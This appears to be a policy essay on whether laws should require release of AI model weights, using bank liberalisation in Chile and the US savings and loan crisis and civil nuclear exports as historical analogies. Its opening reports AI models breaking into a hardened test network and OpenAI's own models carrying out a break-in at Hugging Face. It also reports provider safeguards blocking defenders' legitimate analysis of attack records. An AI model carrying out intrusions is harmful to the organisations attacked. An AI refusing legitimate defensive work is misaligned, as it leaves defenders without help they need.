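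Nobody has established exactly when an open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview appeared, so it is hard to say how much of the repair work came first. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5, a hosted model already on public sale in May, came close to Mythos Preview on most tests of building software attacks. Open-weight models took longer. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GLM-5.2, from June, performed about as well as two Claude models older than Mythos. In July, Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack once in ten attempts; Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it. Epoch AI estimated in October that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If that estimate is right, defenders had about half a year, and by the end of it they had patched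 roughly an eighth of the open-source flaws reported to them.

Defenders also face stronger models before they have finished preparing for the previous ones. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two Astra models broke into the institute's hardened network, which had no deliberately planted way in, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. An organisation that repaired every flaw Mythos Preview could find might still be open to attack by the Astra models.

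The industry has started to demand faster repairs. From January 2027 Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before publishing it, down from 90, because another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) adds that Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for software flaws, will go from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. But a shorter deadline doesn't give maintainers more programmers, and when Anthropic announced the change, it also gave them an extra 30 days for serious flaws that had already passed the old limit.

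### The cost of withholding models from defenders

*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) reports that two of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face, and that OpenAI announced this the following week.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff first tried to analyse the records of the attack with frontier models hosted by commercial providers. The records contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from the attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own servers to reconstruct the timeline and identify which passwords and keys the intruders had touched. They finished in hours what would usually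 take days.

Another security specialist, Krell of the firm Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 because the safeguards on newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis of attacks.

Delaying open release can therefore harm defenders as well as attackers. If Zhipu had waited a year to publish GLM-5.2, Hugging Face would have had to use an older model or do more of the work by hand. Nobody has tested how much worse an older model would have done. Hugging Face's business also depends on open models, so it has an interest in emphasising their value.

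Hosted access with fewer safeguards could solve part of the problem. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved security professionals use its models without some of the usual restrictions. But a company that discovers intruders on its network can't wait for approval, so it would have to apply in advance.

The case is also weaker evidence for publishing the strongest models. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models in cyber capability, yet good enough to analyse the attack. Hugging Face needed a fairly recent model it could run without a provider's permission, and a short delay in releasing frontier weights would still leave such models available.

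### Biology

Building defences against a new virus takes much longer than repairing software. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei compares the task to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute covid-19 vaccines, and expects it to take years even in the best case. If he is right, a delay of several months would leave most of the work undone.

Some defences may be quicker to put in place than vaccines. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. In 2025 she thought the adaptation buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

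A randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 found no evidence that language models helped novices complete a series of laboratory tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus. Four of the 77 novices who could use models completed the series (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 who had only ordinary internet resources (6.6 per cent).

The trial had so few successes that it can't rule out a substantial effect. A trial of this size would miss even a doubling of the success rate more often than not. The models tested dated from mid-2025, so the result gives some reassurance about the open-weight models that had reached that level by early 2026, but little about today's models. The trial also didn't measure how much a model would help a trained biologist.

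The trial weakens the case for delaying the release of models no stronger than those of mid-2025. If a model did give novices real help, Amodei's argument would support delaying it for years. But a delay in one country would not give defenders that much time if developers elsewhere published an equally capable model within months.

### A worked example of delay and exposure

The following numbers are illustrative. Let D be the delay a law requires between a closed model's launch and the publication of its weights. Let L be the open-weight lag, the time until another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, and let T be the time defenders need to prepare. All three are measured in months from the launch.

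The capability becomes open at the smaller of D and L. Exposure is the time during which anyone can download the capability and defenders aren't ready:

Exposure = max(0, T − min(D, L))

Suppose that L is 4 and T is 9.

| Required delay (D) | Month the capability becomes open | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 12 | 4 | 5 |
| No duty to release | 4 | 5 |

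A duty to release after two months adds two months of exposure compared with having no duty, while a 12-month delay adds none, because another developer's model has been available since month 4. With or without the 12-month duty, defenders are exposed for five months unless they work faster or the other developers slow down.

The result depends on other developers continuing to release. If they stopped, the capability would become open only when the law required it. A two-month delay would still cause seven months of exposure, while any delay of nine months or more would cause none, so a fixed 12-month delay would be three months longer than necessary. Legislators could instead require release once defenders are ready or someone else publishes an equal model, whichever comes first. That rule would never add exposure in this example, but it would often produce only a second open model of the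 same strength.

The example also assumes that the other developer's model is equally capable, but public benchmarks may understate the gap. If the true lag were eight months and legislators set the delay at the measured four, exposure would last five months with the duty and one month without it.

The lag also varies by field, and open-weight models seem to trail further behind on cyberattacks. With a cyber lag of 7 months, a four-month delay would raise exposure to cyberattacks from two months to five, even though it looked harmless on a general index. Preparation times vary even more. If defence against a biological threat took 36 months and the lag were 4, exposure would be 34 months with a two-month delay and 32 with a 12-month delay or no duty to release, so the choice of delay would make little difference.

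Finally, the formula treats T as fixed, although open models can help defenders work faster, as GLM-5.2 did at Hugging Face. If release doubled the speed of the remaining work, defenders would finish in month 5.5 with the duty and a two-month delay, and in month 6.5 without the duty. Their exposure to attackers who rely on open models would still be longer with the duty, at 3.5 months rather than 2.5. But an attacker who had the capability from the start, such as a foreign government with its own closed model, would have a month less to use it with the duty. Early release therefore looks better only when the main threat is an attacker who doesn't need open weights.

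## Financial liberalisation before bank supervision

Banking is where economists have most closely studied opening a market before safeguards are in place. For much of the twentieth century, many governments capped the interest that banks could pay and charge, and often decided who got loans. Economists call these controls financial repression, and removing them financial liberalisation. The safeguard is supervision, in which officials inspect a bank's loans, make its owners risk enough of their own money, and close the bank if it cannot repay its depositors. In the 1970s and 1980s, several governments removed the controls first and built up supervision only after a crash.

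In *Financial Openness and the Sequencing of Financial Reform*, Montiel (2003) uses "reform" only for liberalisation combined with a more active government role in the financial sector. He warns that liberalisation without the right institutions can make the financial system itself a source of economic trouble.

### McKinnon's order of liberalisation

The Stanford economist Ronald McKinnon helped make the case against financial repression. When inflation is higher than the interest banks are allowed to pay, savers lose by keeping money in a bank, while favoured firms borrow at a real interest rate below zero. By 1991 he was arguing that governments also have to remove their controls in the right order. *Financial Control in the Transition from Classical Socialism to a Market Economy* sets out such an order for socialist countries moving to markets.

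A government first needs a tax service, because when it gives up control of state firms it also gives up their profits. In China, government revenue fell from 34.4 per cent of national income in 1978 to 19.0 per cent in 1989. A government whose revenue falls like this tends to borrow from the banks, which adds to inflation.

In the first stage, the newly freed firms can't borrow from banks. They invest their own profits or borrow from private lenders who would go bankrupt if they lent badly. Banks begin to lend to these firms only in the second stage, for short periods and against collateral. That stage starts once prices are stable, the government borrows much less and the courts enforce debts, which McKinnon expected to take some years. Firms may buy foreign currency to pay for imports early on, but they may not borrow freely abroad until the domestic capital market has matured. Each step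 therefore depends on meeting certain conditions rather than reaching a set date.

McKinnon put ordinary bank lending so late because of moral hazard, people's tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Governments protect deposits because people use them to make payments. An example with invented numbers shows how that protection affects a bank's choices.

Suppose a bank's owners put in $3 million and collect $97 million in guaranteed deposits. They can make safe loans that are sure to earn $1 million, or lend to property speculators with an equal chance of gaining $20 million or losing $30 million. The speculative loans lose $5 million on average. But the owners can lose only their own $3 million, so they gain 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 3 = $8.5 million on average. The government pays the other $27 million if the loans fail, so it loses $13.5 million on average.

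Without a guarantee, worried depositors would demand higher interest or withdraw their money. A guarantee removes their reason to monitor the bank, so a supervisor has to do it instead. If the supervisor made the owners put in $30 million, the owners would bear the whole loss and choose the safe loans. An insolvent bank is the most dangerous kind because its owners have nothing left to lose and would gain $10 million on average from the gamble.

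### Chile from the 1970s to the crash of 1982

General Pinochet's government took power in Chile in 1973 and inherited a fully nationalised banking system. According to *Good-bye Financial Repression, Hello Financial Crash* (Diaz-Alejandro, 1985), the government auctioned off most of the banks on generous credit and apparently made little effort to check whether the buyers could run them. It freed interest rates and let new finance companies, called financieras, operate with almost no restrictions. After several of these went bankrupt around the end of 1976, it set a minimum amount of capital for newcomers, but hardly anyone inspected the banks' loans.

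The government tried to avoid moral hazard by repeatedly telling the public that it would protect only very small bank deposits and that a bank could fail like any other firm. In 1977 Banco Osorno, an important bank, got into serious trouble. Officials feared that its failure would frighten foreign lenders, so they rescued the bank and all its depositors, and repeated their warning about future failures. Diaz-Alejandro conjectures that most depositors felt fully insured from then on. The banking superintendency did not get significant powers until 1981.

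In July 1979 Chile fixed its currency at 39 pesos to the dollar, and over the next two years it relaxed its limits on borrowing abroad. Short-term loans cost an average of 32 per cent a year above inflation between 1976 and 1982, so a bank could profit by borrowing dollars and lending pesos as long as the exchange rate held. By 1981 the current-account deficit, roughly what a country spends abroad beyond what it earns there, had reached 14 per cent of national income. A few business groups owned both banks and industrial companies, and by late 1982 many banks had lent a quarter or more of their resources to firms in their own group.

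In January 1980, a senior official of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) told a meeting in Santiago that private firms would borrow carefully, "since their survival as enterprises is at stake". It is reasonable to expect this of people who think they will bear the loss.

In November 1981 Chile's central bank had to take control of two important private banks. Foreign lending largely stopped, and in June 1982 the government devalued the peso. By January 1983 a dollar cost 74 to 80 pesos, so firms with dollar debts owed about twice as many pesos as before. National output fell by about 14 per cent in 1982. In January 1983 the government took over five banks, liquidated three and put two under direct supervision. Banks' bad assets had equalled 11 per cent of their capital and reserves at the end of 1980. By May 1983 they equalled 113 per cent, which was more than all the owners' money. The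 government also took on the private banks' foreign debts, which it had always said were not its concern. Foreign banks had apparently cut Chile's short-term trade credit to pressure it into doing so.

Chile gained little from taking the risk. National saving averaged 12.4 per cent of national income in 1975–81, down from 16.3 per cent in the 1960s, and investment was also lower.

It is harder to say how much of the crash came from missing supervision. A history published by the IMF attributes the debt crisis of 1982–83 to large external shocks, including the doubling of oil prices in 1979–80, combined with policy errors in the affected countries. Argentina and Uruguay also freed their banks, supervised them badly and controlled their exchange rates, and their output fell by 11 and 14 per cent. Because all three countries combined these policies, comparing the countries can't isolate the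 effect of any one policy. Diaz-Alejandro himself blames a large share of the crash on the exchange rate.

Two details suggest that supervision mattered. Chile's bad loans had already doubled during 1981, before the devaluation. Montiel points out in *Chile 1982* that private banks and companies did much of the country's foreign borrowing, whereas in most of Latin America the public sector had run up the debts. The Chilean government's budget was roughly balanced, so McKinnon's first step was in place but was not enough.

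Diaz-Alejandro proposed two kinds of financial institution rather than a return to financial repression. One would offer ordinary savers fully insured accounts under tight supervision. The other would offer riskier investments with no insurance and fewer rules, but would have to hold some capital, disclose its assets and its links with other companies, and warn customers plainly. Chile did strengthen supervision, and the Library of Congress' *Banking Reform and the Financial Sector* describes the country's financial sector as highly stable by 1992.

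### The American savings and loan associations

American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent mostly for homes at interest rates fixed for decades. When market rates rose sharply around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, cites a later estimate that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The separate insurer of thrift deposits had only $6.3 billion.

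Congress and the thrifts' regulator decided to let the industry grow out of its losses. A 1980 law raised the deposit guarantee from $40,000 to $100,000 per account and gave thrifts more freedom to lend for land and construction. The Garn–St Germain Act of 1982 removed the limit on loans relative to the property's value, so a thrift could lend a developer the full appraised price. Meanwhile, the regulator cut thrifts' required capital from 5 to 3 per cent of insured deposits and gave new thrifts 20 years to reach it. A new thrift could turn $2 million of its owners' money into $1.3 billion of assets by the end of its first year, which would leave the owners with a stake of about 0.15 per cent, a twentieth of the stake in the example above.

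Accounting rules hid the risk. If a developer wanted $1 million for two years, at 12 per cent annual interest and a $40,000 fee, the thrift would lend $1.28 million and pay itself the interest and fee out of the loan. It could then report healthy income from an unfinished building, and cover any later losses by making more such loans.

Supervision got weaker at the same time. In 1984 a thrift examiner earned $24,775 on average, compared with $37,900 at the Federal Reserve, and thrifts regularly hired away the experienced ones. When the regulator moved its south-western office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, examinations in the district fell by a third. Thrift assets grew by 56 per cent from 1982 to 1985, more than twice as fast as those of banks. Empire Savings, near Dallas, grew from about $13 million to more than $300 million in two years and failed in March 1984.

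The final bill was far above $25 billion. In *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, Curry and Shibut count 1,043 failures between 1986 and 1995, in an industry that began the period with 3,234 institutions. They put the cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion and the industry the rest. Inflation explains part of the increase over the 1983 estimate, which also rested on a rough assumption about the depth of the losses. But most of the increase probably comes from what insolvent thrifts did in the extra years they stayed open.

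In *Lessons from the Savings and Loan Debacle*, written for the Cato Institute, England argues that commentators blame deregulation too much for the thrifts' collapse and are now making the same mistake about the banks. Her objection has some merit, because high interest rates and fixed-rate mortgages caused the first wave of insolvencies, and the old restrictions had kept thrifts in those mortgages. Curry and Shibut also list regional recessions and a change in the tax treatment of property among the causes.

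Like the thrifts, the mutual savings banks held old mortgages and lost money when interest rates rose, but the FDIC insured them. It had the money to close failing ones and closely controlled the others. By its account, their failures cost very little compared with thrift failures. The comparison is rough, because the FDIC has an interest in it and the savings banks worked in different regions. Still, it suggests that an insurer with enough money and good supervisors could have contained much of the damage.

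Reckless thrifts also pushed careful lenders to take more risk. In Texas, thrifts that needed cash bid up the interest on deposits, so every bank in the state had to pay about half a percentage point more. To keep their customers, banks copied the thrifts' loose terms for property loans. When the regulator tried to tighten the rules in 1984, the industry, the administration and important members of Congress opposed it, and some complained of "Gestapo-like" officials. In 1986 and 1987 the industry fought plans to give its insurer more money, and this opposition kept insolvent thrifts open longer.

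### Evidence from many countries

Chile and the thrifts are famous because they went badly, so they are weak evidence of how often liberalisation goes badly. *The Twin Crises* (Kaminsky and Reinhart, 1999) covers 20 countries from 1970 to 1995 and identifies 26 banking crises. In 18 of them, the country had liberalised its financial sector within the previous five years.

That is well above what chance would produce. A country that liberalised once would spend 5 of the 25 years in such a window, so if crises fell at random, about 5 of the 26 would follow a recent liberalisation. But liberalisation was concentrated in the 1980s and early 1990s, when 23 of the 26 crises happened and the debt crisis was also hurting banks. In the 1996 version of the study, Kaminsky and Reinhart say that liberalisation helps to predict banking crises, which does not mean that it causes them. A typical crisis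 came as a country entered recession after a long boom.

Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (1998), in *Financial Liberalization and Financial Fragility*, tried to separate these influences. They used data on 53 countries from 1980 to 1995 and treated a country as liberalised once it had freed interest rates. They estimated how the chance of a crisis in a given year depended on liberalisation, controlling for factors such as growth and inflation. Liberalised countries had more crises. The effect was weaker in countries with strong institutions, especially those with respect for the law, little corruption and reliable contract enforcement.

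This is closer to a test of McKinnon's claim than the count of 18 in 26, since it compares countries that liberalised with and without institutional safeguards. It still falls short because the institutional measures are broad, and a country with honest courts usually has richer citizens and better-trained bank managers as well as better supervisors. Governments also choose when to liberalise, and some may do so because their banks are already in trouble, as the American thrifts were.

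### Growth gains and early winners

More crises do not prove that a country was wrong to liberalise early. Rancière, Tornell and Westermann (2006), in *Decomposing the Effects of Financial Liberalization*, estimated the gains and the losses separately:

Net effect on growth = direct gain − (added chance of a crisis × growth lost in a crisis)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that liberalisation adds 1 percentage point to growth each year but raises the yearly chance of a crisis by 2 percentage points, and that a crisis costs 10 per cent of output. The net gain is then 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.8 points a year. In their data too, the direct gain far outweighed the expected cost of crises.

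The same economists found in *Systemic Crises and Growth* (2008) that countries with occasional financial crises had on average grown faster than countries with steady credit. The usual example is Thailand, which had a severe crisis in 1997 but still grew more over two decades than India, which avoided one. Their explanation is that good firms can't borrow enough where courts are only moderately reliable. If lenders expect a rescue in a general crash, they lend more, and the firms invest more. In this theory, the implicit guarantee that did so much harm in Chile also helps produce growth, so strict supervision from the start could make a country grow more slowly.

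However, they compared countries that liberalised with countries that did not, so their results don't show whether a country that built up supervision first could have had most of the growth with fewer crises. McKinnon could accept those results and still defend his order of reforms. An average gain of 0.8 points a year is also little comfort to someone who lost a job in 1982, because averages don't show who was harmed.

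Another objection to waiting is political. In *Winners Take All* (1998), Joel Hellman found that the main resistance to reform in the former communist countries of Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union came from people who had gained from the first steps and would lose from the next ones. Many economists had expected it to come from the losers, such as laid-off workers. Managers of newly privatised firms stripped the firms' assets and opposed rules that would have protected other shareholders. Bankers borrowed cheaply from the state, lent at market rates and opposed measures against inflation that would have closed the gap. Reform went further in countries where governments changed often and faced real competition at elections than in those where a few insiders held on to power.

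McKinnon's plan seems open to this objection. For some years, old state firms would keep access to state credit while newly freed firms had none, so anyone who could move money from one group to the other would profit. McKinnon saw this danger and insisted that the freed firms not borrow from the state firms either, but a government has to enforce that rule against people with a strong reason to evade it. However, China reformed step by step over decades and grew very fast, so partial reform doesn't always stall.

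The IMF's position on borrowing and investment across borders is now close to McKinnon's and far from what its official said in Santiago in 1980. Its Institutional View, adopted in 2012, holds that opening to these flows brings more benefit and less risk once a country has reached a certain level of financial and institutional development, and that full opening is not the right goal for every country at all times. Countries would normally open to long-term direct investment first and short-term borrowing last. In 2022 the IMF added that a country made vulnerable by its foreign-currency debts may restrict inflows before a surge of foreign money arrives.

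### How far the comparison with model weights holds

These economists were writing about banks, not AI, so applying their findings to model weights requires identifying which parts of the argument depend on how banks work.

Governments can reimpose financial controls after lifting them. Chile tightened its exchange controls after the crash, and Iceland imposed capital controls in 2008 and kept most of them until 2017. This doesn't bring back lost jobs, but it stops further losses and gives supervisors time to catch up. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that requires a model's release before safeguards are in place can't undo it. On this point, the case for putting safeguards first is stronger for weights than it was for banks.

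Government guarantees weaken the comparison between banking and open release of AI models. In Chile and the United States, bankers took large risks because they kept the gains while guarantees covered the losses. A developer that publishes a model under a legal duty has no similar reason to make it more dangerous. Misuse would harm outsiders, as the bank losses harmed taxpayers, but no fund repays them, so nobody grows careless by relying on one. The nearest equivalent would be a law that freed developers from liability for what they publish, which could make them less careful about testing. Because guarantees did so much to cause the banking crises, the finding that 18 of 26 crises followed liberalisation does not show how often open release would lead to serious harm.

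One bank's failure can also cause others, because depositors start to doubt other banks and lenders that the failed bank owes money may fail too. Misuse of a model comes from individual people or groups, and one attack doesn't usually lead to others by itself, although attackers can share their tools. A bank examiner can come back every year and order changes, whereas an evaluator can inspect an open-weight model before release but can't follow the copies. Continuing supervision is possible only with hosted access. Applied to AI, Diaz-Alejandro's two-part system would therefore mean open weights for models whose misuse could do only limited harm and supervised hosting for the rest, which is close to the tiered schemes that some AI researchers propose.

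A country that freed its banks too early mostly hurt itself and its lenders, but anyone in the world can download published model weights. If a government with fast software repair and good disease monitoring required their release, it would also expose countries that have neither. The evidence that strong institutions reduce the risk is therefore less reassuring for weights, because the institutions of the least prepared countries matter too. Chile could also have kept its own banks under control whatever Argentina did, whereas an American delay would not stop Chinese developers from releasing their own weights.

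The growth studies are most useful for judging ordinary harms from AI. If open models lead to somewhat more fraud and also to many useful products, it makes sense to weigh the two against each other, as Rancière, Tornell and Westermann do with banking crises and growth. Their method works because countries recover from banking crises. The world might not recover in the same way from a harm such as an engineered pandemic, and past averages include no example of one.

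The lesson about building safeguards late does carry over to AI. Congress gave thrifts new freedoms while their regulator was losing examiners, and by the time the regulator wanted stricter rules, it faced a larger and richer industry. The same could happen if a duty to release AI models took effect before the government had enough evaluators, because companies that had built products on those models would have good reason to oppose new tests. It would be safer to hire and pay the evaluators before the duty begins, and to give them authority that doesn't depend on a new vote in Congress after something has gone wrong.

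Hellman's argument applies to the opposite mistake, which is stopping after a partial opening. If a law opened frontier models to vetted customers and promised open weights later, developers would keep earning from hosted access, and the vetted customers would have a tool their competitors lacked. Both would gain if the process stopped there, and both could present their objections to going further as concern for safety. A bank with early access to a model like Mythos might sincerely believe that wider release was dangerous while also profiting from the delay. Legislators could weaken this resistance by admitting many customers in the first stage, so that early access is worth less to each. They could also weaken it by giving people still waiting for the weights a part in decisions about the next stage.

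## Civil nuclear exports before international safeguards

Countries that exported nuclear technology in the 1950s found it harder to tighten the rules later than governments that had deregulated their banks too early, because reactors and trained scientists were already abroad when international inspection began. The exporters added safeguards over the next two decades, but these restrained some buyers much more than others.

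Nuclear technology was hard to control because civil and military programmes overlap. A reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat and turns some of the uranium into plutonium. A chemical plant can separate the plutonium from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing, and a few kilograms are enough for a bomb. The other route to a bomb is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium atoms that split easily. Most power reactors need uranium with a few per cent of these atoms and bombs need about 90 per cent, but the same equipment can produce both.

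### From secrecy to Atoms for Peace

Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information* that all American atomic information was "born classified" during the Second World War. The wartime allies at first intended to put safeguards before openness. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada said they would exchange basic scientific literature on atomic energy only once acceptable safeguards could be devised, according to Fischer's (2007) history of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Secrecy did not stop the most capable countries from developing a bomb; the Soviet Union tested one in 1949 and Britain in 1952.

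President Eisenhower changed course in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He suggested that the nuclear powers give weapons-grade uranium and other materials to a new international agency, which could share them with other countries for uses such as agriculture and medicine, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993). The agency's chief purpose was to shrink the American and Soviet stocks until neither side had enough for a decisive surprise attack. Fischer writes in *Looking back* that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind for the agency, and that none was likely to be carried out soon when it started work in 1957.

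Governments went ahead with sharing nuclear technology without the agency. In August 1955 a United Nations conference in Geneva brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and governments declassified a large amount of reactor science for it, including work on separating plutonium from used fuel. Suppliers also signed agreements directly with buyers and set their own conditions, which could be strict or minimal.

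The table lists the main safeguards alongside examples of what suppliers had already provided or agreed to provide. Most of the examples come from Fuhrmann's *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, a 2008 dissertation on why countries trade in civil nuclear technology.

| Date | New safeguard | Already shared or agreed |
|---|---|---|
| July 1957 | The IAEA comes into being, with no inspection rules yet | The Geneva papers; a Canadian promise to build a research reactor in India |
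| January 1961 | First IAEA inspection rules, for smaller reactors | The Indian reactor, running since July 1960; Soviet training for North Korean scientists |
| April 1964 | Rules extended to large reactors | A Canadian design for an Indian power station |
| March 1970 | Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect | A Soviet research reactor in North Korea; an American one in Iran, with weapons-grade uranium as fuel |

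The 1961 and 1964 rules (dates from the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards*) applied only where a supplier or buyer agreed to them, and usually to a single reactor or shipment. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, including material they had produced themselves. In return, the treaty confirmed its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology. The IAEA settled the standard agreement for these inspections, called comprehensive or full-scope safeguards, in 1971. Comprehensive inspection therefore arrived more than 17 years after Eisenhower's speech, and it bound only the countries that joined the treaty.

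### Canada's reactor and India's 1974 test

Canada agreed on 28 April 1956 to build India a 40-megawatt research reactor as development aid, intending it as a teaching tool. The United States supplied heavy water for it, and the reactor became known as CIRUS, after the three countries. India promised only that the reactor and its products would be "employed for peaceful purposes only". The agreement did not define "peaceful" or give Canada any right to inspect the reactor.

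Fuhrmann attributes the weak terms mainly to Canada's foreign policy. Officials wanted a closer partnership with India and feared that the Soviet Union would supply a reactor if Canada asked for too much. They also trusted India because it was a democracy and a fellow Commonwealth member.

Canada asked for stronger safeguards in its later agreements. In December 1963 it agreed to help India build a power reactor in Rajasthan, RAPP-1, and obtained the right to send Canadian inspectors. Three years later it agreed to help with a second, RAPP-2, under IAEA inspection. By then India had separated its first weapons-grade plutonium, in 1964, from fuel used in CIRUS.

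Canadian officials knew about the risk. A briefing prepared for Prime Minister Lester Pearson in the mid-1960s said India had been running CIRUS since the summer of 1963 in a way that favoured weapons-grade plutonium. In 1971 Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned India that using Canadian technology for a nuclear weapon would make Canada reassess its cooperation. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with CIRUS plutonium. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", which let it claim it had kept its promise.

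Fuhrmann, citing earlier research, says India used CIRUS mainly because no safeguards covered it. That is probably right, but comparing the three reactors doesn't clearly show what inspections can prevent. RAPP-1 started only in August 1972, too late to be much use for the 1974 test, and RAPP-2 was still under construction. India also had no reason to break the rules at an inspected reactor while it had an uninspected one.

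Canada suspended its nuclear assistance four days after the test. It then spent two years seeking a promise from India not to use any Canadian supplies, "whether past or future", in an explosive device. India refused, and Canada ended cooperation permanently in May 1976. India's nuclear programme suffered considerably from the loss, but India kept CIRUS and ran it until 2010.

### Supplier rules after 1974

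The test persuaded the main exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed to require IAEA safeguards on what they sold. In 1978 the US Congress went further and barred civil nuclear exports to any country that was not a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, including India, unless it accepted inspection at all its nuclear facilities. The Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992.

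The American law gave the United States some influence over facilities it had not built, because a buyer that wanted future supplies had to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. India still refused. Its Tarapur power station depended on American fuel, and when the United States stopped supplying it, France took over in the early 1980s. In 2005 President Bush promised to seek changes to the law so that trade with India could resume. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) criticised the plan, saying it could harm American non-proliferation aims. The Suppliers Group exempted India in 2008. In return, India placed its civil reactors under inspection but kept its military ones closed to inspectors.

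The rules worked better on countries that depended more on American support or had not yet received the equipment. In the 1970s, buyers in Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan sought reprocessing or enrichment technology, publicly justifying it as part of a nuclear energy programme. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2022, first published in 2017), the United States at least partly succeeded in each case in blocking the export or tightening the safeguards.

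### Whether civil help spread weapons

India's case shows that civil nuclear assistance can help a country make a bomb, but researchers disagree about how often this happens. In *Atoms for Peace*, Weiss (2003) considers it settled that Eisenhower's programme accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) provides the best-known statistical evidence that civil nuclear assistance contributes to the spread of weapons. It draws on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements from 1950 to 2000 to share nuclear technology, materials or knowledge for peaceful use. Fuhrmann argues that assistance gives a country both the means to build a weapon and a group of scientists and officials with an interest in trying. He found that countries receiving more assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat.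 The finding covers help that suppliers regarded as harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors.

His dissertation, which used an earlier version of the analysis, gives the size of the effect. He counted each country's agreements up to a given year and estimated how they changed its hazard rate, roughly the chance that a country with no weapons programme will start one that year. Each additional agreement raised this rate by 11 per cent, after controlling for wealth, industry, conflict and other factors, and raised the rate of acquiring a weapon by 12 per cent. With another research team's dates for the weapons programmes, the figures were 12 and 8 per cent.

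Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, the year it began a weapons programme by one of the two sets of dates. In a model of this type, each additional agreement multiplies the hazard rate by 1.11, so eight more multiply it by 1.11⁸, or about 2.3, an increase of about 130 per cent. Fuhrmann gives the increase as 88 per cent, which is 8 times 11 per cent. The absolute risk would still be small. For example, a yearly chance of 0.2 per cent would rise to about 0.46 per cent.

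Other causes had much larger effects. Having a long-standing rival raised the hazard rate by 868 per cent, and a certain level of industry raised it by 325 per cent. The estimate for agreements depends on the controls, since without them each agreement added less than 2 per cent. In several versions of the model, the estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 per cent. A count of agreements is also a rough measure of help, since Luxembourg had 63, more than India's 39, and never built a power reactor.

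Countries that already want a bomb may seek civil assistance as cover, which could explain the link between civil nuclear agreements and weapons programmes. Fuhrmann tested for this by jointly estimating the effect of each on the other, and the link remained. This weakens the objection, but the test relies on assumptions about which factors influence only agreements or only weapons programmes.

Four critics responded to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had argued in his own research for the importance of the most sensitive transfers, such as bomb designs, weapons-grade material and help with enrichment or reprocessing plants. Fuhrmann included a measure of these transfers in his models and found that they increased the chance of acquiring a weapon, but that ordinary agreements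 still had an effect. Brown and Kaplow later found that even the IAEA's technical assistance made the spread of weapons more likely, as Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) report.

Miller reached a different conclusion by studying power reactors instead of agreements. Between 1954 and 2000, the chance that a country would begin pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 0.17 per cent if it had a working power reactor and 0.25 per cent if it did not. When he also counted reactors under construction, the chance was 0.51 per cent for countries with a reactor built or under construction and 0.20 per cent for those without. This second difference shrank and was far from statistically significant once he controlled for wealth and industry. He lists 28 countries that had nuclear energy programmes and never pursued a bomb.

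Few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons, so these percentages rest on very few cases. The 0.17 per cent figure is based on one country and the 0.51 per cent figure on four. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power. After controlling for other factors, his best estimate for the broader measure was that an energy programme raised the odds of pursuing a weapon by 40 per cent, an increase that would matter if real. His results are good evidence against a very large effect but can't rule out a moderate one.

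The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Miller left out research reactors and training. CIRUS was a research reactor, and more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Spreading knowledge and research equipment may make weapons programmes more likely, while a commercial power station under inspection may add little further risk.

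### The defence of Atoms for Peace

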